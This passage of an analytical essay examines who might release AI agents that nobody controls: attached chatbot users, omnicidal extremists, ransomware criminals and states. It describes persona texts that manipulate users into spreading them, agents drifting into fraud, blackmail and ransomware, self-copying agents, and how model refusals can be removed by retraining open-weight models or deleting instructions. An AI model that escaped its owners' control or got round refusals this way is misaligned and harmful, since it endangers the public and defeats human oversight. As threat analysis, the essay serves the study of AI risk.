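This evidence can't show how common the personas were or how often one survived a move, because Lopez looked for accounts with a distinctive vocabulary and did not take a systematic sample. It is also hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot started a project, because Lopez found only a few transcripts of their private conversations. Lopez thinks the personas often led, and calls many of them parasites because they reinforced their users' false beliefs and got those users to spread more personas.

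One commenter objected that this leaves out what the users believed. If they thought they were helping a sentient being in trouble, the commenter argued, posting strange texts on its behalf was misguided altruism, and comparing them to infected hosts explains very little. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite if its host is happy to help, and that many users were also acting out of an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts.

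Users' beliefs matter for predicting a release, because someone who thinks they are rescuing a friend might take risks that someone who enjoys a writing style would not. Lopez, though alarmed by the personas, also took some responsibility for them. The essay invites readers with an unhealthy attachment to send in their persona's details for an archive. It says that Lopez may run the archived personas together in a community if funding comes through, in which case they would have someone looking after them.

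### What a copy can and cannot preserve

A spore does nothing until someone loads it into a model. Users who want to load one into GPT-4o still depend on OpenAI, which has not published the model's weights. They can ask OpenAI to release the weights, hope that someone leaks them, or build an imitation of GPT-4o on an open-weight model.

*Open Source GPT-4o* calls for people to be able to run the real model at home, with "no cloud, no gatekeepers". It estimates that GPT-4o has between 200 and 500 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 200 to 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Most fans would have to rent a larger machine, so they would still have a gatekeeper, though one much easier to replace than OpenAI.

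The same petition announces guides to two imitations built on open-weight models, the smaller of which has 7 billion parameters. An imitator can give the model a description of the persona and some old conversations before each chat. They can also train it further on such conversations, as Andy Ayrey did with Truth Terminal. Either way, the old conversations show only how GPT-4o answered the messages its user sent, and the new model has to extrapolate from them to answer anything else as GPT-4o would have.

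Researchers disagree about whether users would accept such a copy. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and argues that many users saw the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, as Rui's user did. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), which drew on 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about AI relationships, found that users tend to think of a companion as separate from the system it runs on. Lai's posts came from a protest against one company in the week it removed the model, when the obvious response was to demand it back. The Reddit forums also cover other companion apps and many more kinds of loss.

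Users differ on how well a companion can be transferred to another model. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of one Reddit community, a user says that some people successfully transferred their companions to GPT-5 but that the user's own would be almost impossible to move. *When AI Companions Disappear* cites another study whose participants doubted that a transferred companion was still the same one.

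Making an imitation of a retired model warmer might not satisfy the people who miss the original. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models to test the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold. If the conclusion in its title is right, users were missing something other than empathy, perhaps a familiar way of talking or the history they had with one model. A copy could reproduce the way of talking quite well. It could also repeat facts from the history, but some users would still feel that they had shared that history with a different model.

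Trying to restore a companion can also prolong the distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

### Whether attached users want an agent nobody controls

Most attached users want to keep talking to a model that stays the same, and somebody has to keep it running. An ownerless agent would suit them as badly as it would suit worshippers of AI, because it could stop replying. Its personality might also change. *My Boyfriend is AI* reports that users already complain of a companion's personality changing within a single model version, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions and code could change much more.

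Running an agent all day and night would also cost more than running a companion only when someone talks to it. At a dollar an hour for computing, the agent would cost $8,760 a year, compared with $730 for a companion used two hours a day.

An attached user who distrusts companies can get what they want by running an open-weight model on their own machine. As the owner, they can keep the persona's files, refuse updates and make backups, and they would be unaffected if OpenAI retired all its models.

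Government rules could make an independent agent more attractive. *When AI Companions Disappear* examines users in China during a change in national AI regulation, when switching providers still left them under the same rules. A private copy would also help them, unless the authorities could find it and order its owner to delete it. If the agent had no owner, there would be nobody for the authorities to order, but the user couldn't make sure that it stayed in touch.

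A few attached users might still prefer release. One who is old or ill may want the companion to continue after their death, as some builders have wanted for their own agents, though they could leave it to a friend instead. Another may come to believe that the companion is a person and release it because they think it has a right to be free. The companion may encourage this belief. Lopez found that the personas' texts often described the end of a conversation as similar to death, and a user who reads such messages every night may feel that they have promised to keep the companion alive.

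Users who post spores publicly give up some control, since they can't recall the text once strangers have copied it or decide whether those strangers run it. However, a persona in a chat window is far from being an ownerless agent. Lopez found personas and users writing plans on GitHub for a successor to present-day civilisation, but thought the attempts "very silly". The affected users ranged from teenagers and grandmothers to successful software developers, so a few of them probably have the skills to build an agent.

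## People who want to destroy humanity

Omnicidal people want to kill everyone. Unlike builders, artists, successionists and grieving users, they don't expect any human or machine to gain from an AI agent. Successionists may accept human extinction, but they want a successor to humanity. Most people who might release an agent that nobody can stop have to accept the risk that it will hurt people. Omnicidal people want people to be hurt, so they have less reason than most to keep an off switch.

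### Who would press the button

Researchers who study human extinction have written far more about weapons than about the people who might use them. The philosopher Émile Torres tried to correct this in *Agential Risks* (2016) by imagining that everyone on Earth had a button that would end the world, and asking who would press it. To cause extinction on purpose, a person would have to want every other human dead and place no value on their own survival.

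Most terrorists would not want to kill everyone, because their plans need survivors. As Torres points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. People who hate one nation or religion want their own side to outlive it. Suicide bombers usually accept death so that their group will survive. Someone seeking revenge wants particular people to suffer. Any of these people can be extremely dangerous and might accept mass death as a means to an end, but an agent that killed everyone would defeat their purpose.

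Torres thinks a few kinds of people might press the button:

- Some have a private grievance. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, apparently in revenge for bullying, and then killed themselves.
- Some think the planet would be better off without humans. In 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded that people stop having children.
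- Some religious groups believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.
- Negative utilitarians think the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this seems to require killing everyone, since the dead can't suffer.

Torres also lists states, which are unlikely to want extinction, and superintelligent AI. A programmer who deliberately made such an AI hostile would count as dangerous too, even though the AI would do the killing. Someone who released a less capable omnicidal AI agent would be in much the same position.

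Some of the other people Torres cites wanted to destroy civilisation but leave people alive. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed people with bombs, but his larger aim was to end industrial society. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a dispute over zoning, flattened a series of buildings with an armoured bulldozer. He was the only person who died, and sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone.

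In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later sorted such people by aim as well as motive. They may want to kill a large part of the population, destroy civilisation, set off a global war or cause extinction. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, for example, said he would sacrifice himself to press a button that would kill millions of people, which would fall far short of extinction and leave billions alive.

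Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, killed others but hoped to survive. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American group, killed only themselves, expecting to board a spacecraft after death.

### Problems with the list

The button test is a guess about what people would do with a power they never had. Torres thinks Harris and Klebold, who attacked their own school, would have pressed the button, but that assumes their hatred would have extended to billions of strangers.

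Justin Meggitt, who studies religion at Cambridge, would drop the label "apocalyptic terrorism", and his objections are relevant to Torres's religious category. In *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"*, he complains that scholars use the word for different things and assume that such beliefs control everything a group does. Members may hold them superficially, and groups are often most violent when the beliefs are fading and people have begun to leave. Jehovah's Witnesses, who are not violent, have kept apocalyptic ideas at the centre of their faith for generations. Meggitt also criticises a scholar who blamed the Book of Revelation for the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik's hatred of Muslims on the strength of one quotation in a 1,518-page manifesto. In a longer treatment, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, he concedes that people will probably keep using the term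 and asks them to define it more narrowly.

This is a good reason not to infer from a group's preaching that its members would destroy humanity if they could, but it doesn't rule out that someone would.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson, commenting on a list of people who had expressed omnicidal urges, pointed out that such a list leaves out anyone who wants to kill everyone but has kept quiet about it. Historical examples are therefore skewed toward people who say dramatic things, and discreet people would be harder to stop. Knutsson also thought it important that classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as well as suffering, could arguably endanger humanity too.

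Luke Kemp, a researcher on global catastrophes, is quoted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge as saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from "secretive, unchecked, power". In a 2023 chapter, Torres accepts that this matters and proposes combining Kemp's approach with the study of people who want to destroy humanity. The two fit together well for AI agents, because a lone releaser would depend on a model that some powerful organisation had paid to train.

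### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a belief that the world was about to end. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Aum ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. Bleek draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row, from a study that Bleek worked on in its early stages.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he said it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek thinks Aum's failure in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections prompted the last change. The group had spent millions of dollars on them and won hardly any votes.

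Its violence also grew in stages. Members secretly disposed of the body of a follower who had drowned in a ritual, then killed his best friend, who wanted to leave, and later murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes. Each crime made the next easier and made it harder for anyone to leave.

By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and some two dozen properties. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Yet the programme doesn't seem to have harmed anyone. Members who accidentally exposed themselves to what they had made reported no ill effects. The group lacked practical experience, lost interest quickly and underestimated technical problems. Its members were also fascinated by science fiction ideas, such as guns that would atomise human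 bodies and mirrors several miles across in space. Asahara eventually decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

Aum's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands, according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023). The apocalyptic war that Asahara wanted did not follow, and police arrested him and other leaders.

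Asahara expected to emerge from that war as a new Christ, so he wasn't omnicidal. He would have had a strong reason to keep control of any agent he launched, because an uncontrolled one might have killed the people who were supposed to inherit the world. The same is true of RISE, a radical environmental group that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe, which wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries.

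Aum's incompetence is only partly reassuring. Bleek warns that a later group might be less inept, and that repeated failure did not deter Aum. The group also had years to keep trying. Neighbours of one Aum building complained to the police about a foul smell, and officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured many others and destroyed the clinic's building, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*.

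The department attributes the attack to a belief that non-existence is best and that nobody should be born without their consent. This combines two positions that can be held separately. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to have children, and pro-mortalists think it is better to be dead. Someone who objects to creating people without their consent should also object to killing them without it. An FBI official said that the anti-natalist movement had existed for at least ten years and that this was the first violence to come out of it (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

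Bartkus's one alleged helper, Daniel Park, 32, met him in fringe online forums where they shared their opposition to human procreation, according to Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025) in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*. Prosecutors accused Park of supplying materials and visiting Bartkus to experiment with them. Park flew to Europe four days after the bombing, and Polish authorities detained him before the end of the month. Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody* reports that he died weeks after his arrest, so no jury decided whether the accusations were true.

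No law enforcement agency had been following either man closely. According to Campbell's *What we know about the man the FBI believes bombed*, the city's police chief thought people in Bartkus's chat rooms must have known he was planning something and should have reported it.

As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had found no violent group or individual that explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism. Bartkus's beliefs came close to it, which makes this motive harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. But destroying one clinic could not have had much effect on how many people are born, and the clinic was closed and no embryos were damaged. Bartkus also recorded a manifesto, posted a countdown and set up a phone to film the explosion, so he apparently wanted living people to pay attention. In 2023 an anonymous person told ChaosGPT, an early AI agent, to destroy humanity and showed its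 progress online. It is similarly unclear whether that person wanted it to succeed or wanted to create a spectacle.

### What an ownerless agent would offer

An ownerless agent would keep working after the person who released it died or went to prison. Neither Aum nor Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, had anything like this. Bartkus died in his first attack, and police caught his alleged helper within two weeks. In 1990, police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about.

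Most criminals also need a way to escape, partly so that they can enjoy what they gained. Somebody who is willing to die doesn't need one, and an agent could continue their work after they died or were imprisoned.

For someone who wants to destroy humanity and expects to die or be caught soon, an agent that nobody controls is a better choice than one they control. While they are free, control helps them because they can correct the agent's mistakes. It is no use to them once they are dead, and if they are in prison it could work against them, because investigators might find the password or persuade them to hand it over.

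Releasing an agent no one controls would also prevent the releaser from reversing the decision. Suicidal crises often pass, and so may the hatred or despair that comes with them. A person in that state might see a later change of heart as weakness and want a release they couldn't undo. If they recovered, they would have to live with an agent they no longer wanted and couldn't stop.

An agent might also appeal to people who hate humanity but wouldn't press Torres's button because they aren't ready to die. The button immediately kills whoever presses it, but an agent that took years to destroy humanity would let them go on living in the meantime.

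Finally, an agent could do some of the work of accomplices without having to be converted to a cause. Kallenborn and Ackerman are reassured that a group, though much more capable than an individual, needs nearly all its members to want the same thing, and that few ideologies could unite people around killing everyone. Followers can also lose their faith or go to the police, as some of Aum's might have done if they had not been implicated in its crimes. However, an agent under its owner's control would help just as well, so the only reasons to give up control are the benefits that come after the owner's death or arrest.

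### Failure and drift

An agent that survives for years isn't necessarily a threat to humanity. It might only copy itself between servers and steal passwords. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that a direct attack on human survival would take extraordinary capability. They consider an artificial superintelligence as one possible means, but in 2023 they put the immediate risk from it at zero because nobody had built one. Agents have become far more capable since then, but the 2026 self-replication experiments tested whether agents could spread, which is much easier than killing everyone.

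A negative utilitarian who released an agent to end suffering would add to it if the agent only injured or killed some people and left billions of others frightened and grieving. Torres similarly argues that a negative utilitarian would choose a weapon very likely to kill everyone over one that would make more people suffer. An unreliable agent is therefore a poor choice for a negative utilitarian, but its unreliability wouldn't deter someone who acts out of hatred, because they might be content with any amount of harm.

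The agent could also drift from its goal. Hu and Fangting's warning about "feral" agents applies here, since an agent that has to pay for its own computing will tend to do whatever brings in money rather than try to kill its customers. Strangers could also interfere, as trolls did with Spore.fun's agents. If an omnicidal agent dealt with the public, many people would have reason to try to change its goal, and its releaser would not be there to restore it.

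### Refusal

Developers train their models to refuse to help with mass killing, so someone who wants to release an agent to destroy humanity faces an obstacle that an artist or a hobbyist doesn't. The model may refuse at the start or stop partway through. Companies have also added safeguards beyond training. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

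An AI agent has more chances to refuse during a long project than in a single conversation. If it had a 1% chance each day of recognising what it was doing and stopping for good, the chance that it would still be working after a year would be 0.99^365, or about 2.5%. Real refusals are less independent from day to day than this calculation assumes, because an agent that has accepted an instruction for a month may be more likely to accept it the next day. An agent can also do harm without ever facing a request that looks harmful.

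The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is mixed evidence, because one of OpenAI's agents declined to take part but others carried on. The agents were trying to complete a test, and many more would probably have refused if their stated goal had been to kill people. But the attack shows that agents built on the same company's models can respond differently to the same situation, and that one agent's refusal doesn't necessarily stop the rest.

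A releaser could also look for a model that doesn't refuse. The company behind a closed model can notice a suspicious account and cut it off, but people with the right skills can retrain an open-weight model to refuse much less. Changing an agent's instructions is even easier, since anyone who runs the agent can delete a line, as the OpenLife researchers did for legitimate reasons.

Refusal is therefore a serious obstacle for a person with little technical skill and a weaker one for an expert. An expert can get around it but has to use a model somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, which is a disadvantage because the task would require extraordinary capability.

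According to the Department of Justice, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus used it to research explosives in January 2025, four months before the bombing. The department doesn't say whether the application refused any of his questions. The records helped investigators afterwards, but nobody appears to have acted on them before the bombing.

### Whether a few such people are enough

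The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives the main argument for worrying about even a few people who want to destroy humanity. Sources of violence such as hatred, cults and psychotic episodes are fairly rare in their extreme forms, he says, and the people affected generally don't have the means to cause a catastrophe. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he argues that a publicly available recipe for a dangerous AI would give them the means. One or a few genocidal people could then cause a catastrophe, particularly if the necessary code and hardware were cheap.

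Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate the rest. But they call the likelihood that terrorism will cause existential harm "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", because terrorists' ambition has always vastly exceeded their capability. Someone would have to want everyone dead, have rare skills, obtain the means and avoid attention for long enough to use them. Bartkus and Park were two people working from a garage, and even Aum, which met more of these conditions than most, failed.

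The historical record supports Kallenborn and Ackerman, but it comes from a time when anyone planning destruction on this scale needed many capable helpers. Agents could weaken that limit more than any of the others. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that the risk from a new technology depends on how much specialised equipment and experience people need to use it. If building a superintelligence required an enormous data centre, they would worry more about a radicalised employee with access to one than about a stranger with a laptop. They also expect safety standards to do little against terrorists, who can ignore them.

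Bengio's argument assumes abilities that no publicly available AI agent had shown by late 2026. He was describing systems more intelligent than humans, and he said at the time that existing AI was not powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions. Defenders will also have capable AI, probably better than what a lone releaser can get. Neither point is much reassurance if an attack succeeds before anyone notices it, and even if each person's chance of success is tiny, the total risk grows with the number of people who have the means.

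Isolation also both hinders and protects an attacker. A loner has nobody to supply missing skills or point out mistakes, but also has fewer people who might report them. Even someone who talks in chat rooms can escape notice, as Bartkus did. In their 2011 CNAS study of Aum, Richard Danzig and his co-authors compared dealing with extremist groups to Russian roulette, because many of the chambers are harmless but some are loaded. The comparison fits AI agents fairly well, except that an agent that failed the first time could try again.

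If someone who wanted to destroy humanity released an agent now, it would most likely refuse the task, lose track of it or run out of money. But that person could do serious harm without coming close to causing extinction. An agent that attacked hospitals or power supplies could kill people, and it would still be running when the police found the person who released it.

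## Criminals and others who want profit

Someone who releases an agent for profit has to get paid, and they can't make the agent pay them if they no longer control it. This isn't a problem for a person who wants to destroy humanity, who needs nothing back from the agent. Criminals already ignore the law, and the threat of liability deters them less than it deters a company. But research on ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, shows that crime for profit takes a lot of management.

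### What an extortionist has to control

Large ransomware gangs run like companies. *Money Over Morals* (2023) analyses more than 168,000 leaked internal messages from Conti, one of the most prolific gangs. The messages date from a time when ransomware victims were paying over $600 million a year. In them, Conti's members discussed recruitment, salaries, negotiations with victims and ways to turn cryptocurrency into cash. The gang could not have paid those salaries from ransoms sent to a wallet that none of its members could open.

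A gang also has to persuade victims that paying will work. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models extortion using one number, τ, for trust in the attacker and another for how credible the threat is. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if it never recovered its files. If it thinks payment has a 90% chance of bringing them back, it should be willing to pay up to $900,000, but at 10% only $100,000. A gang with a long record of keeping its word can then charge nine times as much for the same attack as one that victims barely trust.

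The gang LockBit depended on this sort of trust, according to research by Max Smeets described in Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*. An international police operation seized LockBit's servers and website in February 2024 and also destroyed the gang's reputation. An ownerless agent would start with no reputation, and nobody could step in if its decryption tool failed.

Giving up control could strengthen the threat, though. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) notes that if criminals lower the ransom for one victim, every other victim will want the same discount. They may do better to set one price and refuse to haggle. But a victim who has turned down the first price knows that the criminals would rather take less than get nothing, so the criminals' refusal to haggle is credible only if they are known to be tough. If nobody could call off an agent, its refusal would be credible from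 the start.

Criminals can get much of this benefit from a simple timer. A program called Jigsaw demanded a fixed ransom of between $20 and $150, depending on the version, and permanently deleted some of the victim's files every hour until none were left after 72 hours. The criminals behind such a program can let the software carry out the threat while they keep control of the wallet. Most attackers don't want a fixed price, since almost all genuine ransomware lets the victim make a counteroffer, according to *Ransomware Negotiation*. Haggling lets them charge a large company more than a small one.

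Criminals also need to choose their victims, because some attacks bring more police attention than they are worth. In May 2021, the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline and interrupted fuel supplies on the US East Coast. The gang then promised to vet its partners' targets, but it still shut down within days, and American investigators recovered most of the ransom.

Finally, a criminal needs to be able to stop the agent. Suppose someone has made $2 million from an agent that still brings in $50,000 a month, and each month of attacks adds a 5% chance that police will trace them and seize all the money. The expected loss is $100,000 a month, twice the income, so they should shut the agent down. If they can't, its attacks will keep producing evidence against them.

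### How criminals have used AI so far

A person appears to have been in charge in every case of AI-run extortion that investigators have described in detail. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from each. A human directed the campaign throughout, according to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an assessment of the criminal market up to August 2026.

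The security firm Sysdig reported a more autonomous attack in July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case in which a language model drove a complete extortion operation. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's server and left a ransom note. But it displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom.

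The payment address was also odd, because Bitcoin's documentation uses the same address as an example. Clark could not tell whether the attacker owned that wallet or the model had reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The wallet has received about 46 bitcoin over its history, and someone empties it after every deposit.

In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a human chose the victim, set up the operation and provided the servers. About three weeks later, the attackers returned to the same compromised machine with new software built to encrypt AI models and their training data. They had fixed the mistake with the key, and ZeroFox concludes that the operator had learned from the first attempt. If they had released the agent from their control, it might have kept destroying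 data without earning anything. An agent able to revise its own code could perhaps have fixed the fault, but only if it had worked out why nobody was getting their files back.

People and models seem to have divided the work in a more recent attack on British schools. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 report from the security company Bitdefender, examined the time between the attacker's commands. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, no matter how much of the command had changed, while new tasks took minutes to begin. We would expect this timing if a person chose each step and a model handled the retries. This is an inference, because Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, and someone may have been copying text to and from a chatbot by hand.

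Statistics on AI and crime seldom distinguish between attacks by how much of the work the AI did. An attack can be "linked" to AI whether a model edited an email or carried out the whole break-in, so the figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is not evidence that criminals are giving up control of their AI agents.

ZeroFox expects the leading gangs to use AI for separate parts of an attack but to be slow to adopt fully autonomous attacks. Their income depends on victims believing that they will get a working decryption tool if they pay, and autonomous agents are still unreliable. Newcomers with less to lose will probably experiment first. Some will probably resemble FunkSec, an inexperienced gang that used AI to help write its software and demanded only about $10,000 on average. It handled its keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could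 publish a free decryption tool. Groups like this are more likely to lose control of an agent by accident than to give up control on purpose.

Criminals can probably do more than the public cases show, because the most capable gangs have good reason to hide their tools. But a gang that keeps an agent secret for its exclusive use still controls that agent.

### Three ways to divide the money

A developer with a lawful business faces a less stark choice, because they can give up part of their control and still get paid. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for the money that an agent and its copies earn. In the first, the developer and all the copies share one wallet. In the second, each copy has its own wallet and sends the developer a fraction of its surplus whenever its balance passes a set level, which they compare to a tax. In the third, each copy has its own wallet and the developer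 gets nothing.

Their poster-designing agent earns $4.25 per job after running costs. Suppose the developer's share in the second arrangement is 20%.

| Arrangement | Developer's power over the money | Developer's income per job | Jobs needed to earn the developer $850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wallet | Can withdraw all of it | $4.25 | 200 |
| Private wallet that pays a share | Receives 20% but can't touch the rest | $0.85 | 1,000 |
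| Independent wallet | None | $0 | No number is enough |

The agent that pays a share has to complete five times as many jobs as the one with a shared wallet to earn its developer the same amount. The real gap could be wider, since the first agent pays nothing until its balance reaches the set level. But the shared wallet also has to pay for new copies, so a developer who withdraws the full $4.25 every time leaves no money for them.

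A person can receive a share of an agent's earnings without being able to direct or stop it. An agent with a private wallet could therefore make its releaser rich even though no one controls it. This arrangement is the most plausible way for the profit motive to lead to a release.

A releaser who wants a share of the agents' earnings can't enforce payment. An agent that pays the releaser 20% keeps $3.40 per job, so if a new copy costs $340 to launch, it can afford one after 100 jobs. An agent that has stopped paying needs only 80. If copies can change their own code, some may stop paying, either by mistake or deliberately, and those will multiply faster. The releaser's income would then shrink as a share of what the agents earn, and might disappear. A developer could prevent this by shutting down copies that don't pay, but then the agents would have an owner. The releaser's share is more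 secure if the agent can't copy itself or rewrite its code, or if a smart contract that it can't avoid splits every payment.

### Whether independence earns more in the long run

Qu and colleagues discuss the objection that developers have too little incentive to build fully self-sovereign agents, because an agent that is harder to control may not make its developer a profit. They reply that many of the risks to an agent come from the platforms it uses, which can suspend its account, limit its access or change their rules. An agent that depends less on any one platform is harder to disrupt or rob, so it may earn more over its lifetime.

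The reply can be correct if bans are frequent and independence prevents enough of them. Suppose an agent with a shared wallet earns its developer $425 a week but has a 20% chance each week of a permanent ban. It lasts five weeks on average and brings in $2,125. A more independent version earns only $85 a week, but if its weekly chance of a ban is 2%, it lasts 50 weeks on average and brings in $4,250. If that chance were 4%, the two versions would bring in the same amount.

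The developer gets nothing from an agent with a fully independent wallet, however long the agent lasts. The argument therefore supports giving up some control over the money, but not all the income. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, though they say fully independent wallets give the strongest protection against interference.

A platform that bans accounts for automation will probably do so whoever holds the wallet. A developer can reduce that risk by running the agent on several platforms, without giving up the off switch. Giving up control helps more against seizure, because a court can't usefully order a developer to hand over money they have no way to reach. But the developer can't spend that money either, so they would do best to take their profits out regularly and leave the agent only what it needs to operate.

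Regular payments have another drawback for a criminal, because they leave a trail on a blockchain that anyone can read. A fully independent agent would not leave this trail because it would not pay the criminal anything, but the criminal would then need a motive other than profit to release it. Qu and colleagues suggest that people who choose independent wallets may be running an open-ended experiment.

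### When a criminal might give up control

A criminal under pressure from the police may decide that an agent isn't worth the evidence it creates. They could just shut it down, but some may panic, destroy the password and leave the agent running. Others may leave it running deliberately, hoping that crimes that continue after their own involvement ends will look like someone else's work.

The creators of Mirai, malware that took over home cameras and routers to flood websites with traffic, did something similar in 2016. As attention from investigators grew, one of them published the source code, and other criminals built their own versions. The three creators still pleaded guilty the following year. The new versions had owners too, so publishing the code was closer to giving away a tool than to releasing an ownerless agent. If Mirai had been an agent that could pay its own running costs,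 it could have kept operating without a new owner.

Control also matters less to someone who profits only once, from the disruption itself. Suppose a trader bets against a company by borrowing 10,000 shares and selling them at $50 each. An agent then disrupts the company's business, and the trader buys the shares back at $40, making $100,000 before costs. The money comes from the stock market, so the agent never has to pay the trader anything, and the trader has no use for it after the trade. But an agent that stopped on a fixed date would make the trader just as much, and one that kept running would give investigators more reason to find out who had bet against the company.

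A promoter can profit from the release itself. Someone who launches an agent with its own cryptocurrency token can keep a large holding and sell it while interest is high. If buyers are excited by the claim that nobody controls the agent, giving up control raises the token's price, and after the sale the promoter has little financial reason to care what the agent does. Such a plan could work, since Spore.fun's early buyers put a lot of money into tokens before the agents had done much. Of the profit motives, this one best fits an ownerless agent. But many buyers don't check whether an agent is really independent, so a promoter could also fake its independence and keep the ability to shut it down.

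Some criminals might prefer to sell agents to others. ZeroFox found chatbots for criminals on sale at prices from about $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access. These chatbots write scam emails and malicious code on request but don't carry out attacks by themselves. By August 2026 ZeroFox had seen no packaged attack agents for sale, and it thinks the people who can build them are keeping them for their own use.

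If such agents go on sale, each buyer will own their agent. A seller who charges by the month needs a way to cut off customers who stop paying, while one who sells lifetime access has less reason to keep any control. Neither seller is trying to make an agent that nobody controls. Sales could still lead to more releases by supplying capable agents to people who couldn't build one, including some who aren't seeking profit.

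### Agents that start out honest

An agent released to earn money honestly may later turn to fraud. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects many self-funding agents to compete for online piecework and drive prices down until the work barely covers their costs. If the price of a poster fell from $5 to $0.80, an agent with running costs of $0.75 per poster would make five cents on each and need to sell 85 to match its earlier profit on one. Suppose a fraud costs the same to attempt and brings in $20 one time in ten. The agent would then make an average profit of $1.25 per attempt, 25 times what it makes on a poster.

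Qu and colleagues warn that an agent which adjusts its methods to increase its revenue may find that illegal work pays better, even if no one told it to break the law. It could then refine its scams according to what succeeds, whereas ordinary malware keeps doing what its author wrote. Ball suggests that agents could also search public data for evidence of affairs and other secrets to use for blackmail. Websites already let agents hire people for physical jobs, and Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that recruits couriers to distribute drugs.

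Copying would make the problem worse. Suppose one agent in a hundred turns to crime, and the criminals multiply by 30% a month while the honest agents multiply by 10%. The criminals would be in the majority after 28 months, even if no other agent turned to crime. This would happen only if crime stayed that profitable and police and platforms removed both kinds at the same rate. In practice they would probably put more effort into removing the criminals.

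Developers can train models to refuse illegal work, and Qu and colleagues think this could reduce the drift considerably but not prevent it entirely. An owner is a second safeguard because they can check what the agent is doing and switch it off. But owners don't always want to check, especially when the agent is making money. A releaser who receives 20% of an ownerless agent's earnings is in a worse position than a careless owner, because they would profit from its crimes but couldn't stop them.

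The law could make that arrangement less attractive. Qu and colleagues want anyone who enables or benefits from an agent's deployment to remain liable, even if victims could sue the agent itself. The payments to the developer would then help prove that the developer had benefited. This liability would matter much less to an anonymous releaser, or to a criminal who works under a government's protection, than to a registered business.

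Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents because it would shut them out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. He would give each agent a permanent identity, let law-abiding agents trade, blacklist criminal ones, and freeze their assets. This would give an agent a reason to stay honest if it had more to lose from blacklisting than it could gain from fraud and couldn't easily get a new identity.

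His argument concerns agents that already exist, but a ban would also affect how many people release new ones. It would probably have the most effect on developers who want a lawful profit, because courts can reach their businesses and bank accounts. It would have much less effect on people who release agents for other reasons.

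## States and proxies that want to deny responsibility

A government that attacks another country's computers has much less to fear from courts than a business does. It mainly risks retaliation, sanctions and damaged relations, and other governments will hesitate to respond in these ways if they are unsure who was responsible. States therefore value deniability, the ability to disclaim an act because nobody can convincingly trace it to them. An ownerless agent might seem ideal for this because after launch it would receive no orders for anyone to intercept.

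### How investigators identify an attacker

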